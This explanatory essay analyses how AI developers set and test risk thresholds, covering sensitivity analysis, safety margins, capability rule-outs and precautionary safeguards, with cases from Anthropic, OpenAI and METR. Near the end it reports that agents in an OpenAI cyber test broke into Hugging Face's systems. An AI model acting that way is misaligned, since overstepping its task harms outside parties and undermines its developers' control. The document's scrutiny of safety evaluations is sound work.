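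Developers could also report the chance that the risk exceeds the limit, which is about 26 per cent here. Murray and colleagues think decision-makers may prefer a similar measure, the probability that harm exceeds a stated amount, to a single expected figure. Reporting the chance of exceeding the limit forces someone to decide how high a chance is too high.

Whoever writes the rule should make this choice before seeing the results. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds can give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. In this example, a company could pass without altering any input by quoting the median and calling it the best estimate, a common use of the phrase.

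Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, suggest that the kind of risk estimate developers need depends on its purpose. Drawing on a workshop of 22 experts, they suggest that enforcing a threshold may require conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates, while rougher or lower-bound estimates may be enough for deciding which safeguards to build first.

### Finding the inputs that matter

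The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time and holds the others at their central values. How far the analyst moves each input can reverse their ranking. If the analyst raises each input in the example by a tenth, uplift looks the most important. Raising it from 1.4 to 1.54 increases the added risk by 35 per cent, because only the part above 1 counts, while raising the chance of success by a tenth increases the added risk by only 10 per cent. If the analyst instead moves each input across its plausible range, the chance of success shifts the answer by about 0.02 and uplift by about 0.009. The second method is more useful for a developer deciding what to investigate, because it accounts for how uncertain each input is.

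Changing one input at a time also misses the effect of changing inputs together. In the example, no single change takes the added risk above 0.02, but setting both inputs to the top of their ranges takes it to 0.081, or 16 times the limit.

A global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together and measures how much of the spread in the results comes from each. If uplift also has a lognormal distribution, matched to the trial's interval and independent of the chance of success, the mean added risk rises to about 0.0063. The chance of success by itself accounts for about 45 per cent of the variance, and uplift by itself for only 8 per cent. The other 47 per cent comes from the interaction between the two, which an analyst who varied one input at a time would miss.

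Murray and colleagues ran a global sensitivity analysis on their cyber models, measuring how much the distribution of total risk changed when they fixed one of the four inputs. All four inputs contributed to the uncertainty to a similar degree. This is useful to know before paying for further research, because it suggests that one good study would not resolve the uncertainty.

Global analysis has its own weakness, because it depends on how the inputs are related. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models assume the inputs are independent, and that this is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Allowing for such links is laborious because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of inputs, from 10 pairs with five inputs to 45 with ten.

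The invented example has only one such pair of inputs, and their correlation determines whether the mean added risk is within the limit. Skilled groups may have a better chance without AI and gain less from it. If the logarithms of the two inputs have a correlation of −0.5, the mean falls from 0.0063 to 0.0024, which is within the limit. But skilled groups may instead gain more from AI because they know how to use the model well. With a correlation of +0.5, the mean rises to 0.0113, more than twice the limit. Both explanations are plausible, and the range given for each input is the same in either case.

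Neither kind of analysis can reveal a scenario that the analysts left out, or an effect missing from the formula, such as the extra attempts discussed above. Sensitivity analysis works well for parameter uncertainty but poorly for model and completeness uncertainty. To test a model's structure, analysts need a second model built differently. Jackson and colleagues favour keeping several models, as climate scientists do. Agreement between the models gives some reason for confidence, and disagreement shows which assumptions matter. This only works if the models are really different, because teams that rely on the same few experts could easily make the same mistake.

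### Margins on the estimate and margins on the limit

Developers can apply a safety margin to the risk estimate or to the limit it is compared with. In the first case, they use a deliberately high estimate, such as the 95th percentile, instead of the central one. In the second, they set a working limit below the level at which harm would become unacceptable, for example 0.0025 when the real limit is 0.005.

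If a large pipe breaks in a water-cooled nuclear reactor, the fuel heats up until emergency cooling takes effect. American rules require the calculated peak temperature of the cladding, the metal tube around the fuel, to stay at or below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 degrees Celsius). Engineers who use realistic simulations instead of deliberately pessimistic ones have to allow for the uncertainty in them. The usual standard is the 95/95 rule, which requires 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of cases stay within the limit.

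The two figures of 95 per cent do different jobs. One concerns the variation between cases, since the size of the break, the reactor's power and the behaviour of the coolant can all differ. The other concerns the number of simulations, since a small sample may happen to miss the hot cases. A common way to meet the rule uses a result that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941. Engineers run the simulation 59 times, each time drawing new values for all the uncertain inputs, and compare the hottest result with the limit. The chance that all 59 runs fall among the coolest 95 per cent of cases is

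0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

so engineers can be just over 95 per cent confident that the hottest run is above the 95th percentile. If even that run stays within the limit, the design passes. This is the same arithmetic as the bound on failure rates after a clean run of tests, applied to simulations.

The 95/95 value provides a margin on the estimate. A second margin, between the limit of 2,200 degrees and the temperature at which the cladding would actually fail, is meant to cover errors in the simulation.

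An AI developer could copy the procedure in an afternoon. A risk simulation of the kind described here takes little compute, so the developer could run it 59,000 times and make the sampling error negligible. In the invented example, with uplift fixed at 1.4, the 95th percentile is 0.02 and the model fails. The example also shows that such a rule is strict, because when the 95th percentile is ten times the median, the median can be no more than a tenth of the limit.

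The evidence behind the inputs is harder to copy. Nuclear engineers can heat real fuel rods in a laboratory and check their simulations against the results, whereas the distributions in an AI risk model come mostly from experts' opinions about events that have never happened. A 95/95 result would then mean 95 per cent confidence about what the experts believe, which is much weaker than 95 per cent confidence about the world.

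Risk models also include only a limited number of scenarios, so many current methods may give only lower bounds on the total risk, Jackson and colleagues report. The 95th percentile of a lower bound is not an upper bound on the total risk. A margin on the estimate scales with the uncertainty the analysts recorded, so it can't cover routes to harm they never considered. A developer needs a margin on the limit to cover those, and there is no formula for its size.

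### The buffers developers have used

Few developers could apply either margin to risk itself, because most haven't stated a limit on it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies and gave each company less than 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. The paper argues that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. The European Union's code of practice also has a clause on margins. Developers have instead applied their safety margins to capability tests.

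One kind of buffer is an alert threshold, a test result lower than the one that would indicate a model has reached the capability threshold. Google DeepMind's framework uses "early warning" evaluations, which are meant to flag models that may reach a capability threshold before the next round of testing. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google judged that the model had not reached the capability threshold, but said it would test more often and speed up work on safeguards. The company kept alert thresholds when it revised the framework in September 2025. OpenAI's April 2025 framework similarly uses "indicators", scores on automated tests that suggest a model may have reached a threshold and prompt closer examination.

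One kind of safety margin is a promise to retest a model after a set amount of growth. The early frameworks measured growth in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. In 2023, OpenAI planned to run its evaluations at every doubling of effective compute, and Anthropic at every fourfold increase. Google DeepMind followed in 2024 with every sixfold increase. Anthropic also designed its tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the real threshold. Because Anthropic retested at every fourfold increase, a model that was below the alert in one round of testing could not cross the threshold before the next, at least if effective compute predicted capability well.

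Developers have largely dropped these fixed multiples. OpenAI removed the doubling rule in its 2025 revision and instead tied testing to planned releases and significant changes in a system. Google DeepMind now says it will test regularly. Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in 2024 and began relying on informal forecasts of how much scores would improve before the next round of testing. It kept a fourfold trigger for retesting until February 2026, when it rewrote its policy to rely on its Risk Reports and on separate analyses of significantly more capable models.

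Developers had a fair case for the change, since compute is an imperfect guide to capability and they can now improve a model a great deal after its main training run. But the replacements leave more to judgement, because "significantly more capable" depends on who is deciding, whereas an outsider could at least ask whether effective compute had grown fourfold. Stelling and colleagues found that such revisions had weakened some commitments without clear justification.

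A buffer should also be large enough to cover the growth in capability before the next test and the error in the present one. For Claude Opus 4.6, the top of METR's interval was about five times its central estimate of 12 hours. If a developer set a threshold at 24 hours and an alert at 12, the gap between them would be well within the measurement error. Developers rarely explain the size of their buffers in these terms in their frameworks, so it is hard to know whether any buffer was large enough.

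### Are the numbers falsely precise?

Calculations like these can look more scientific than they are. A result of 0.0053 has two significant figures, but its inputs may be wrong by a factor of ten. Ziosi and colleagues point out that quantitative scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk. Adding detail to the model may make this worse. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe doubted that complex models were worthwhile with such poor data, since every additional step requires another guessed number.

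Murray and colleagues, who build risk models, reasonably argue in their methodology paper that a number is much easier to prove wrong than a word like "significantly". If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage from cyberattacks and losses stay flat, everyone can see that the model needs revising. Numbers also show where people disagree. Two experts who both call a risk "low" may have in mind probabilities that differ by a factor of 100.

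Another reply is that the ranking of the inputs by importance can be right even when the total is wrong. In the invented example, suppose the true number of attempts is 5 a year instead of 0.5. Every result becomes ten times larger and the central estimate goes from a pass to a clear failure, but the chance of success still matters more than uplift. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that two models might give very different figures for annual damage but still show the same safeguard reducing it most.

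This reply is right about errors that multiply everything equally, but it doesn't hold for errors in the ranges. If better intelligence showed that the unaided chance of success was between 0.5 and 2 per cent, that input would shift the answer by only 0.003, and uplift would become the more important of the two. Rankings may not transfer between scenarios either. In the nine cyber models, the input that contributed most to the increase in risk differed from one scenario to the next. (One negative finding did hold throughout, which is that the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.)

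Even a reliable ranking would only help a developer decide what to measure next. In this example, that would be how often attackers succeed without AI, which is a question more for intelligence agencies and historians of weapons programmes than for people who test models. To decide whether to deploy, the developer needs the total risk, or at least an upper bound on it, which is the least trustworthy part of the calculation.

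## The argument that a model is not capable enough

A developer can avoid most of the risk calculation if its model lacks an ability that the harm requires. A model that doesn't improve an attacker's chances adds almost no risk, no matter how many attackers there are. In February 2026, Anthropic made this argument about novel weapons and automated research, two of the four catastrophic risks it considered.

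### From an easy test to a hard task

If causing some harm takes a certain ability, and any model with that ability would pass a certain test, then a model that fails the test lacks the ability and can't supply it to anyone. For example, Anthropic considers it much harder to develop a new biological weapon than to make a known one. A model that can't help experts plan how to make a known weapon shouldn't be much help in developing a new one.

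Passing a test proves much less than failing one, because a model can have every skill the test covers and still lack something the real task needs. One failure on a well-chosen test can therefore outweigh several passes, and a developer that sets the passes aside isn't necessarily cherry-picking. But a test no longer supports the argument once a model passes it, so as models improve, the developer has to keep finding harder tests that the models still fail.

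The inference also depends on three premises. The test must be easier than the real task in the respect that matters, and the testers must have brought out the model's best performance. The harm must also be impossible without the ability in question, even by a route that nobody has listed.

Some invented numbers show how much elicitation matters. A developer starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that its model has the dangerous ability. A model without the ability would fail the test 90 per cent of the time, and a well-prompted model with it would fail 10 per cent of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to

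(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.027

or about 3 per cent. If poor prompting would make an able model fail half the time, the same failure only lowers the chance to 12 per cent.

Premises about what the harm requires are harder to check. A common one is that making a weapon takes tacit knowledge, hands-on skill that people learn by practice and that a chatbot supposedly can't teach. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments relying on this premise may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His success is weak evidence about biology, but it gives developers a reason to defend the premise instead of assuming it.

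### Novel weapons in February 2026

Anthropic based its rating for novel weapons on seven evaluations, all biological. Four were sets of questions or computer tasks. In the other three, experts either worked on a project with the model's help or probed it for dangerous assistance (red-teaming).

| Evaluation | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Creative biology questions | 0.603 | People with PhDs: 0.14 |
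| Short computational biology tasks | Crossed the lower threshold on 6 of 6 and the upper on 3 of 6 | A lower and an upper threshold for each task |
| Bioinformatics | 0.732 (for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5) | Human experts: 0.623 |
| Difficult biological data analysis | 0.615 | Humans: 0.573 |
| Planning trial with PhD-level experts | 5.6 critical failures on average | Ruled out at 1.8 or more |
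| Trial on novel biological work with PhD-level experts | Some results worried some experts, but none worried them all | None |
| Two days of expert red-teaming | Sped up research but did not consistently produce new ideas | None |

The model scored higher than people on all three tests that had a human baseline, and more than four times as high on the creative biology questions. In the planning trial, however, the experts' plans had about three times as many critical failures as Anthropic required for a rule-out. The red-teamers found the model useful for summarising papers and producing many ideas quickly, but also found that it invented citations, agreed with its users too readily and was poor at telling good ideas from implausible ones.

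Anthropic did not publish a formula for combining these results, but its reasoning is fairly clear. It treated the question sets as general signs of ability and gave more weight to the work with experts, which resembled the threat more closely. It concluded that Opus 4.6 could not give well-resourced groups substantial help or bring novices up to the necessary level. This weighting is reasonable, because a model can score well on general biology and still be of little use to a weapons team.

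However, few of the evaluations could have given strong evidence that the model was dangerous. Anthropic had set numerical thresholds for only two of them. Opus 4.6 was well on the safe side in the planning trial, but it crossed half of the upper thresholds on the computational tasks. Anthropic described the creative biology questions as a weak signal with no clear link to a threshold. Even a perfect score on those questions would not have shown that the model was dangerous, so a developer could explain away any score.

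The planning trial is stronger evidence, but it also has limits. A real team could test its plan in a laboratory and correct mistakes, so a plan that fails on paper might succeed after a year's work. Anthropic also compared the plans with a fixed threshold and gave no figure for experts working without the model, so the result measures the quality of the plans but not how much the model improved them.

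Elicitation was also incomplete. Anthropic had removed some training data to make the model less dangerous, and thought a sophisticated attacker who stole the model's weights could plausibly undo the effect with further training. The scores may therefore be about right for someone using the model through Anthropic's products but too low for such an attacker.

The weakest premise concerned what the harm requires. Because Anthropic had no detailed threat model, it could not name an ability that a weapons team would need and that Opus 4.6 lacked. It could only show that the model was unreliable at several things such a team would probably want. The rating of "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" fits these mixed results quite well, but only because attempts are also rare and Anthropic judged the whole sequence from attempt to use to be highly unlikely.

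### The staff survey on automated research

The other threat was that AI might automate research and development so fully that technology advances faster than governments and companies can handle. Rapid progress could shift the balance of power between countries, or let AI systems with dangerous goals do enormous damage. Anthropic rated this risk "very low". It focused on AI research, the field it knows best, and treated that field as an early proxy for other areas of research and development.

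For Opus 4.6, the company again argued from an easier task to a harder one, reasoning that a model that can't replace one entry-level researcher can't replace all of Anthropic's research staff. But the automated tests no longer showed that the model fell below even the entry-level standard. It had saturated most of one internal set of AI research tasks. On another it scored 0.613, when a score below 0.6 would have let Anthropic rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. However, Opus 4.6 solved only about 21 of 45 hard software problems, and Anthropic estimated, with low confidence, that progress had been steady for a year.

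The main remaining evidence was a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software, and reported that no participant thought this more likely than not. Staff said that the model could not manage week-long, loosely defined tasks by itself and lacked the background to set priorities. They also estimated that it raised their productivity by between 30 and 700 per cent, with a median of 100 per cent.

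The headline result was weaker than it looked because the lowest available answer, "unlikely", covered any chance below 50 per cent. Anthropic would have got the same result if all 16 people had believed the chance was 40 per cent.

Five of the 16 had also first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Four then gave answers below 50 per cent, but the fifth never answered the question directly.

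### METR's objections

Anthropic had disclosed the five higher answers and its explanation of them in the system card for Opus 4.6. METR learned about the answer options and the fifth person's missing answer when it reviewed the automated-research section with access to non-public material. In its original review, METR (2026) called it a significant problem that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a negative one. METR dropped the objection from an updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), because Anthropic was expected to correct this.

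The updated review still found significant problems with the survey. METR objected that an answer of "under 50 per cent" can't support a rating of "very low", and suggested adding an option such as "under 1 per cent" or letting people give any percentage. It also doubted that staff can judge such things accurately, because its randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it sceptical of what people report about AI's effect on their own work. It was especially sceptical of guesses about what a model could do with better software when staff had only just started using that model.

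METR considered the survey's other faults minor. The sample of sixteen was small. Anthropic told staff in the title and introduction that it would use the survey to decide whether a safety threshold applied, and in one heading it asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". It also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them, though it had access only to summaries of the conversations.

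Following up on only one kind of answer can bias a survey even when nobody applies pressure. Some of the 11 people who answered "unlikely" may also have misunderstood the threshold, but Anthropic did not ask them to reconsider, so its corrections could only reduce the number of worrying answers.

METR's most important objection was that Anthropic's argument dealt mainly with full automation, while Anthropic's threshold covered models that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. Progress might accelerate dramatically if AI carried out all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the research direction. METR was therefore uncertain whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low.

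METR also wanted Anthropic to justify using AI research as an early proxy for risk in other fields. METR thought Anthropic was probably right that AI research would pose risks first, but Anthropic had presented no evidence for this, such as comparing models' performance with that of experts in each field. If AI automated a dangerous field of biology first, tests of AI research would give no warning.

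Despite these objections, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating any important field. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had been limited to the evidence in Anthropic's report.

Months of public use provide good evidence, but only after release. They supported Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 after the company had already acted on it, and they will be less relevant to a much more capable successor. Before release, the developer's own tests have to be good enough without that evidence, and METR found that Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 were not good enough.

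### Both arguments by August

Anthropic's next Risk Report, published in August 2026, covered more capable models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company now accepted that its models might give significant uplift to groups seeking novel weapons. Anthropic still placed them below its threshold, which since May has required a model to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise rather than just "significantly help".

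The rating for novel weapons was still low with substantial uncertainty, as Webull reported. This time, however, Anthropic put numbers on the sequence of events. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August document, recounts them. Anthropic estimated a 1 to 10 per cent chance that a given threat actor tries to make such a weapon, a 1 to 10 per cent chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5 to 20 per cent chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident. Multiplying the highest and lowest figures gives

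0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 1 in 500

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000

for each threat actor. Anthropic's overall estimates ran from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what ten such actors would produce.

Mowshowitz thinks several of these numbers are too low. He expects a large state would try much more often if it believed it could succeed, and he thinks the historical record supports a much higher estimate for use, especially accidental use. He also objects to treating 1 in 50 as the high end when Anthropic calls the threat model especially uncertain. Even without his changes, the range spans a factor of 400. Testing the model mainly helps estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds, so better tests would remove only part of that uncertainty.

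For automated research, Anthropic lowered its confidence and raised its rating from "very low" to "low". Its best task-based tests had saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis by a cybersecurity blogger. Claude was writing a large majority of the code added to Anthropic's products, and the company believed this made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

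The comparison with an entry-level researcher was also becoming less useful for ruling out the harm. Mowshowitz reports that a substantial number of engineers now thought the models might fully replace junior staff within several months. Anthropic therefore argued that its models could not replace its entire research staff, a much higher bar and one closer to the harm itself.

To test this, Anthropic introduced CoBench, a set of technical problems that its staff had already solved. A model's score is the percentage of these problems whose underlying cause it can diagnose, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent. Claude Mythos Preview scored 54.8 per cent, Mythos 5 scored 50.3, and a more capable model that Anthropic keeps for internal use scored 62.8. The internal model scored 12.5 points higher than Mythos 5, and two more gains of that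 size would take the score past 85.

The 85 per cent threshold is a judgement, and it could be too high or too low. Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview already solved reliably, which keeps the test from saturating but makes it harder than the staff's ordinary work, so a model might be able to replace researchers at a lower score. But diagnosing old problems is only part of a researcher's job, and a model could do it very well without knowing which problems to work on next.

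Anthropic responded to part of METR's criticism. It looked for acceleration in other fields, including robotics, biotechnology, semiconductors and weapons development, and mostly found little so far. This is better than assuming that AI research will accelerate first, although the estimate of a 10 per cent speed-up in robotics came from a single interview.

Anthropic made the same argument about a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, in September. It used automated tests and tests with people, and concluded that the model could not replace the specialists needed for a novel weapon. An independent review by MCNAIR pointed out that this finding depended heavily on the tests with people. The reviewers knew of no automated test for this threshold more recent than one from May. Tests with people are slow, so a company that releases models every few weeks may struggle to repeat them each time.

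### Do thresholds move when models approach them?

Mowshowitz expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, Anthropic or any of its competitors would change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. He thinks this defeats the purpose of committing in advance, because a company in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why the crossing doesn't count. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, since they would never set strict ones if they couldn't relax them later, but he wants them to have much better evidence first, especially when a release is pending.

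The timing of the change on novel weapons is consistent with the charge. Anthropic put the revised threshold into effect on 26 May, two days before it released the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, the company had already judged that Mythos Preview had probably crossed the lower threshold for known weapons, and that the model could save even experts substantial time. The dates don't establish a motive, since a company might also rewrite a definition before a release simply because it is about to use it.

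Anthropic said it changed the wording because the new version tracks the threat better, and this argument has some merit. "Significantly help" is vague enough to cover a good literature search, and in February the red-teamers had already called Opus 4.6 a useful force multiplier. Testers can design a trial around whether a model replaces a particular kind of specialist. But Mowshowitz worries that the new threshold covers only models that replace specialists. A model that replaced nobody could still help a team by making each of its specialists much faster, and the old wording would have covered that.

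The change on automated research is easier to defend. In February the threshold was "dramatically" accelerating research, but it didn't specify by how much. By August Anthropic had defined it as automated AI research doubling the pace of progress from what it was before AI contributed. This quantifies the acceleration that METR said Anthropic had neglected. Anthropic regards a doubling as an early warning, because it most fears progress equivalent to multiplying computing power by between a thousand and ten billion within a year.

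The numerical threshold is hard to apply because Anthropic has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI. On Anthropic's own capability index, the Mythos models were several months ahead of the trend, but the company believed that AI had not caused the jump. Outsiders have little way to check this, and a company reluctant to declare the threshold crossed could attribute any future jump to something other than AI.

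Mowshowitz's charge is strong on novel weapons. Anthropic's models went from offering no meaningful uplift to possibly offering significant uplift, but they remained below the threshold because the threshold's definition had changed. Anthropic could have judged the same models against both definitions and published both results, so that readers could distinguish a change in the models from a change in the definition. Its rating of "low" may still be right, but once a developer accepts that a model may help significantly, the rating has to depend more on how few groups will try and how well safeguards stop them.

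## Assuming the threshold is crossed and limiting access

A developer that can't show its model is too weak to be dangerous can assume the opposite and protect the model accordingly. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections although it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. These protections against misuse and theft were stricter than those for any earlier Anthropic model.

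The rule, which Anthropic's policy at the time followed, is that a threshold counts as crossed until the developer has ruled it out.

### The burden moves to the safeguards

Under the precautionary rule, a developer whose test is inconclusive adds safeguards as if the model had crossed the threshold. It no longer has to argue that the model is harmless, which is hard to do with an inconclusive test, but it does have to show that its safeguards are good enough.

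OpenAI's staff compile a Safeguards Report, which lists how severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each possibility, the evidence that they work, and the residual risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group then decides whether it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the company's leaders accept or reject its recommendation.

The developer still needs a hazard estimate, because the required quality of the safeguards depends on it. If a model without safeguards would add h harmful events a year, and safeguards stop a share s of them, the residual risk is h × (1 − s). To keep this within a limit L, the safeguards must stop at least

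s = 1 − L/h

With the invented limit used earlier, 0.005 events a year, the requirement rises quickly:

| Events added per year without safeguards | Share the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 95% |
| 1 | 99.5% |

A developer that has merely failed to rule out a threshold doesn't know which row applies to its model.

Developers deal with this partly by ruling out the next threshold up. Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 only after ruling out the need for stronger protections. That finding was easier to support because the model was further from the higher threshold, but it had the same weaknesses as any other finding that a model is below a threshold. The method also stops working once a model reaches the highest level a developer has defined.

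### The cost of each mistake

A developer can restrict a harmless model or fail to restrict a dangerous one. Needless restriction has real drawbacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's own research systems takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models being monitored. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards on its Astra model could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). But failing to restrict a dangerous model could lead to the harm that OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent, which is death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

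Suppose a needless restriction costs one unit, a missed danger costs K units, and p is the chance that the model is dangerous. If the safeguards work perfectly, restricting the model is the better choice when

p × K > 1 − p, or p > 1 / (K + 1)

If missing a danger is 20 times as bad as restricting a safe model, the developer should restrict the model whenever p is above about 5 per cent. In the earlier example of a model that fails a capability test, the remaining chance that it was dangerous was 3 per cent if the test used good prompting and 12 per cent if it used poor prompting. The developer could release the model without extra safeguards in the first case but not in the second. If missing a danger is 1,000 times as bad, the cut-off falls to 0.1 per cent and the developer should restrict the model in both cases.

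Developers could take this reasoning further than they usually do, because safeguards are imperfect and withholding the model is also an option. Suppose p is 12 per cent, K is 1,000 and the safeguards stop 90 per cent of the harm. Releasing the model with safeguards then has an expected loss of 0.12 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 12 units from the harm that gets through. If the loss to society from withholding the model would be smaller, the developer should withhold it. Unequal losses can therefore justify adding safeguards without showing that release with them is acceptable.

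Anthropic had a more practical reason to apply the protections to Opus 4 before it was sure they were needed, since this gave it time to test and refine them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that preparations began when an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, still didn't require the protections. The decision was also reversible, and Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later found Opus 4 to be below the threshold.

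### What has triggered the rule

The most informative evidence for Opus 4 came from a trial, summarised in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

The group with Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, plus or minus 13 points, against 25 per cent for the control group. The central estimate of uplift was therefore 2.53 times, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8. But an uplift of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70 per cent, which is within the range of 50 to 76 per cent, even before allowing for error in the control group's score. The group with Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released at the same time, scored 42 per cent, plus or minus 11 points. The top of that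 range corresponds to an uplift of only 2.1, and Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3.

Every participant who used Opus 4 in the trial made critical failures, so the trial doesn't show that the model could have helped anyone to complete a weapon. In a separate exercise, biosecurity experts thought it substantially increased the risk at certain stages, but they also found errors that would have stopped many attackers. The evidence was mixed, and Anthropic used the rule to decide which of two readings to act on.

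Anthropic has since made that choice its default. It uses automated tests to compare new models with Opus 4, and gives ASL-3 protections to those with similar or greater general capabilities. It keeps the expensive uplift trials for weaker models, where the result could change the level of protection. This is a sensible way to spend a testing budget, but it leaves the hazard from the strongest models largely unmeasured, because assuming that a model has crossed a threshold doesn't show how far beyond it the model has gone. In February 2026 Anthropic was still reporting Opus 4's uplift figure for its ASL-3 models, and it acknowledged "significant uncertainty" about how much risk Opus 4 and its successors posed.

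OpenAI has used the rule for both biology and cybersecurity. In June 2025, it set out how it would strengthen its safeguards as its models approached the High threshold for biology. The next month it treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as having reached that threshold, though it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as having reached the High threshold for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that it had.

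The biology tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) show how the rule can also enter the scoring. OpenAI compared four results with "indicative thresholds", mostly based on how well experts did:

| Test | Score as answered | Score with refusals counted as correct | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
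| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct to get a conservative upper bound, because a model that refuses a question may know the answer. Astra passed three of the four thresholds with refusals counted this way, and two on its actual answers. OpenAI treated Astra as High "precautionarily", while noting that two of the tests it passed may be saturated and that laboratory studies could still change the conclusion. Astra passed none of the four tests OpenAI ran for the next level, Critical.

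Google applied a weaker rule in 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the company's alert threshold for cyberattacks. Under this rule, a developer prepares for a model to cross the capability threshold without assuming that it already has.

### Astra at the top level

The rule is much harder to follow at OpenAI's Critical level, the highest in its framework. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, but for a Critical model, the April 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified standards for safeguards and security controls at that level. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models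 reached that level.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, let other work continue, and began monitoring every use in which the model acted as an agent. If it had acted as though the threshold was crossed, it would have stopped developing the model until the missing standards existed.

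OpenAI did slow its training in other ways. In July, agents in one of its cyber tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI then paused some reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that on 18 August OpenAI was still rewriting its framework.

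On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The release began two days later.

The evidence for calling Astra Critical was strong but not uniform. OpenAI's experts had the model attack real software without giving it ideas or direction. In 29 hours it broke through the defences of a browser build that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and it took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

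The definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI's expert-led tests covered a browser and an operating system. A company determined to avoid the label could have cited Irregular's result and kept Astra at High. OpenAI seems to have chosen the more cautious interpretation, and deserves some credit for that.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI met its own condition for going ahead. The closest its announcement comes to a Critical standard is a requirement that safeguards "robustly prevent" malicious users from carrying out the attacks that define the threshold, and another that they quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes without authorisation. Neither requirement includes a number. OpenAI published them on the same day it declared Astra's safeguards sufficient, so outsiders can't tell whether it set the standard before it saw the results.

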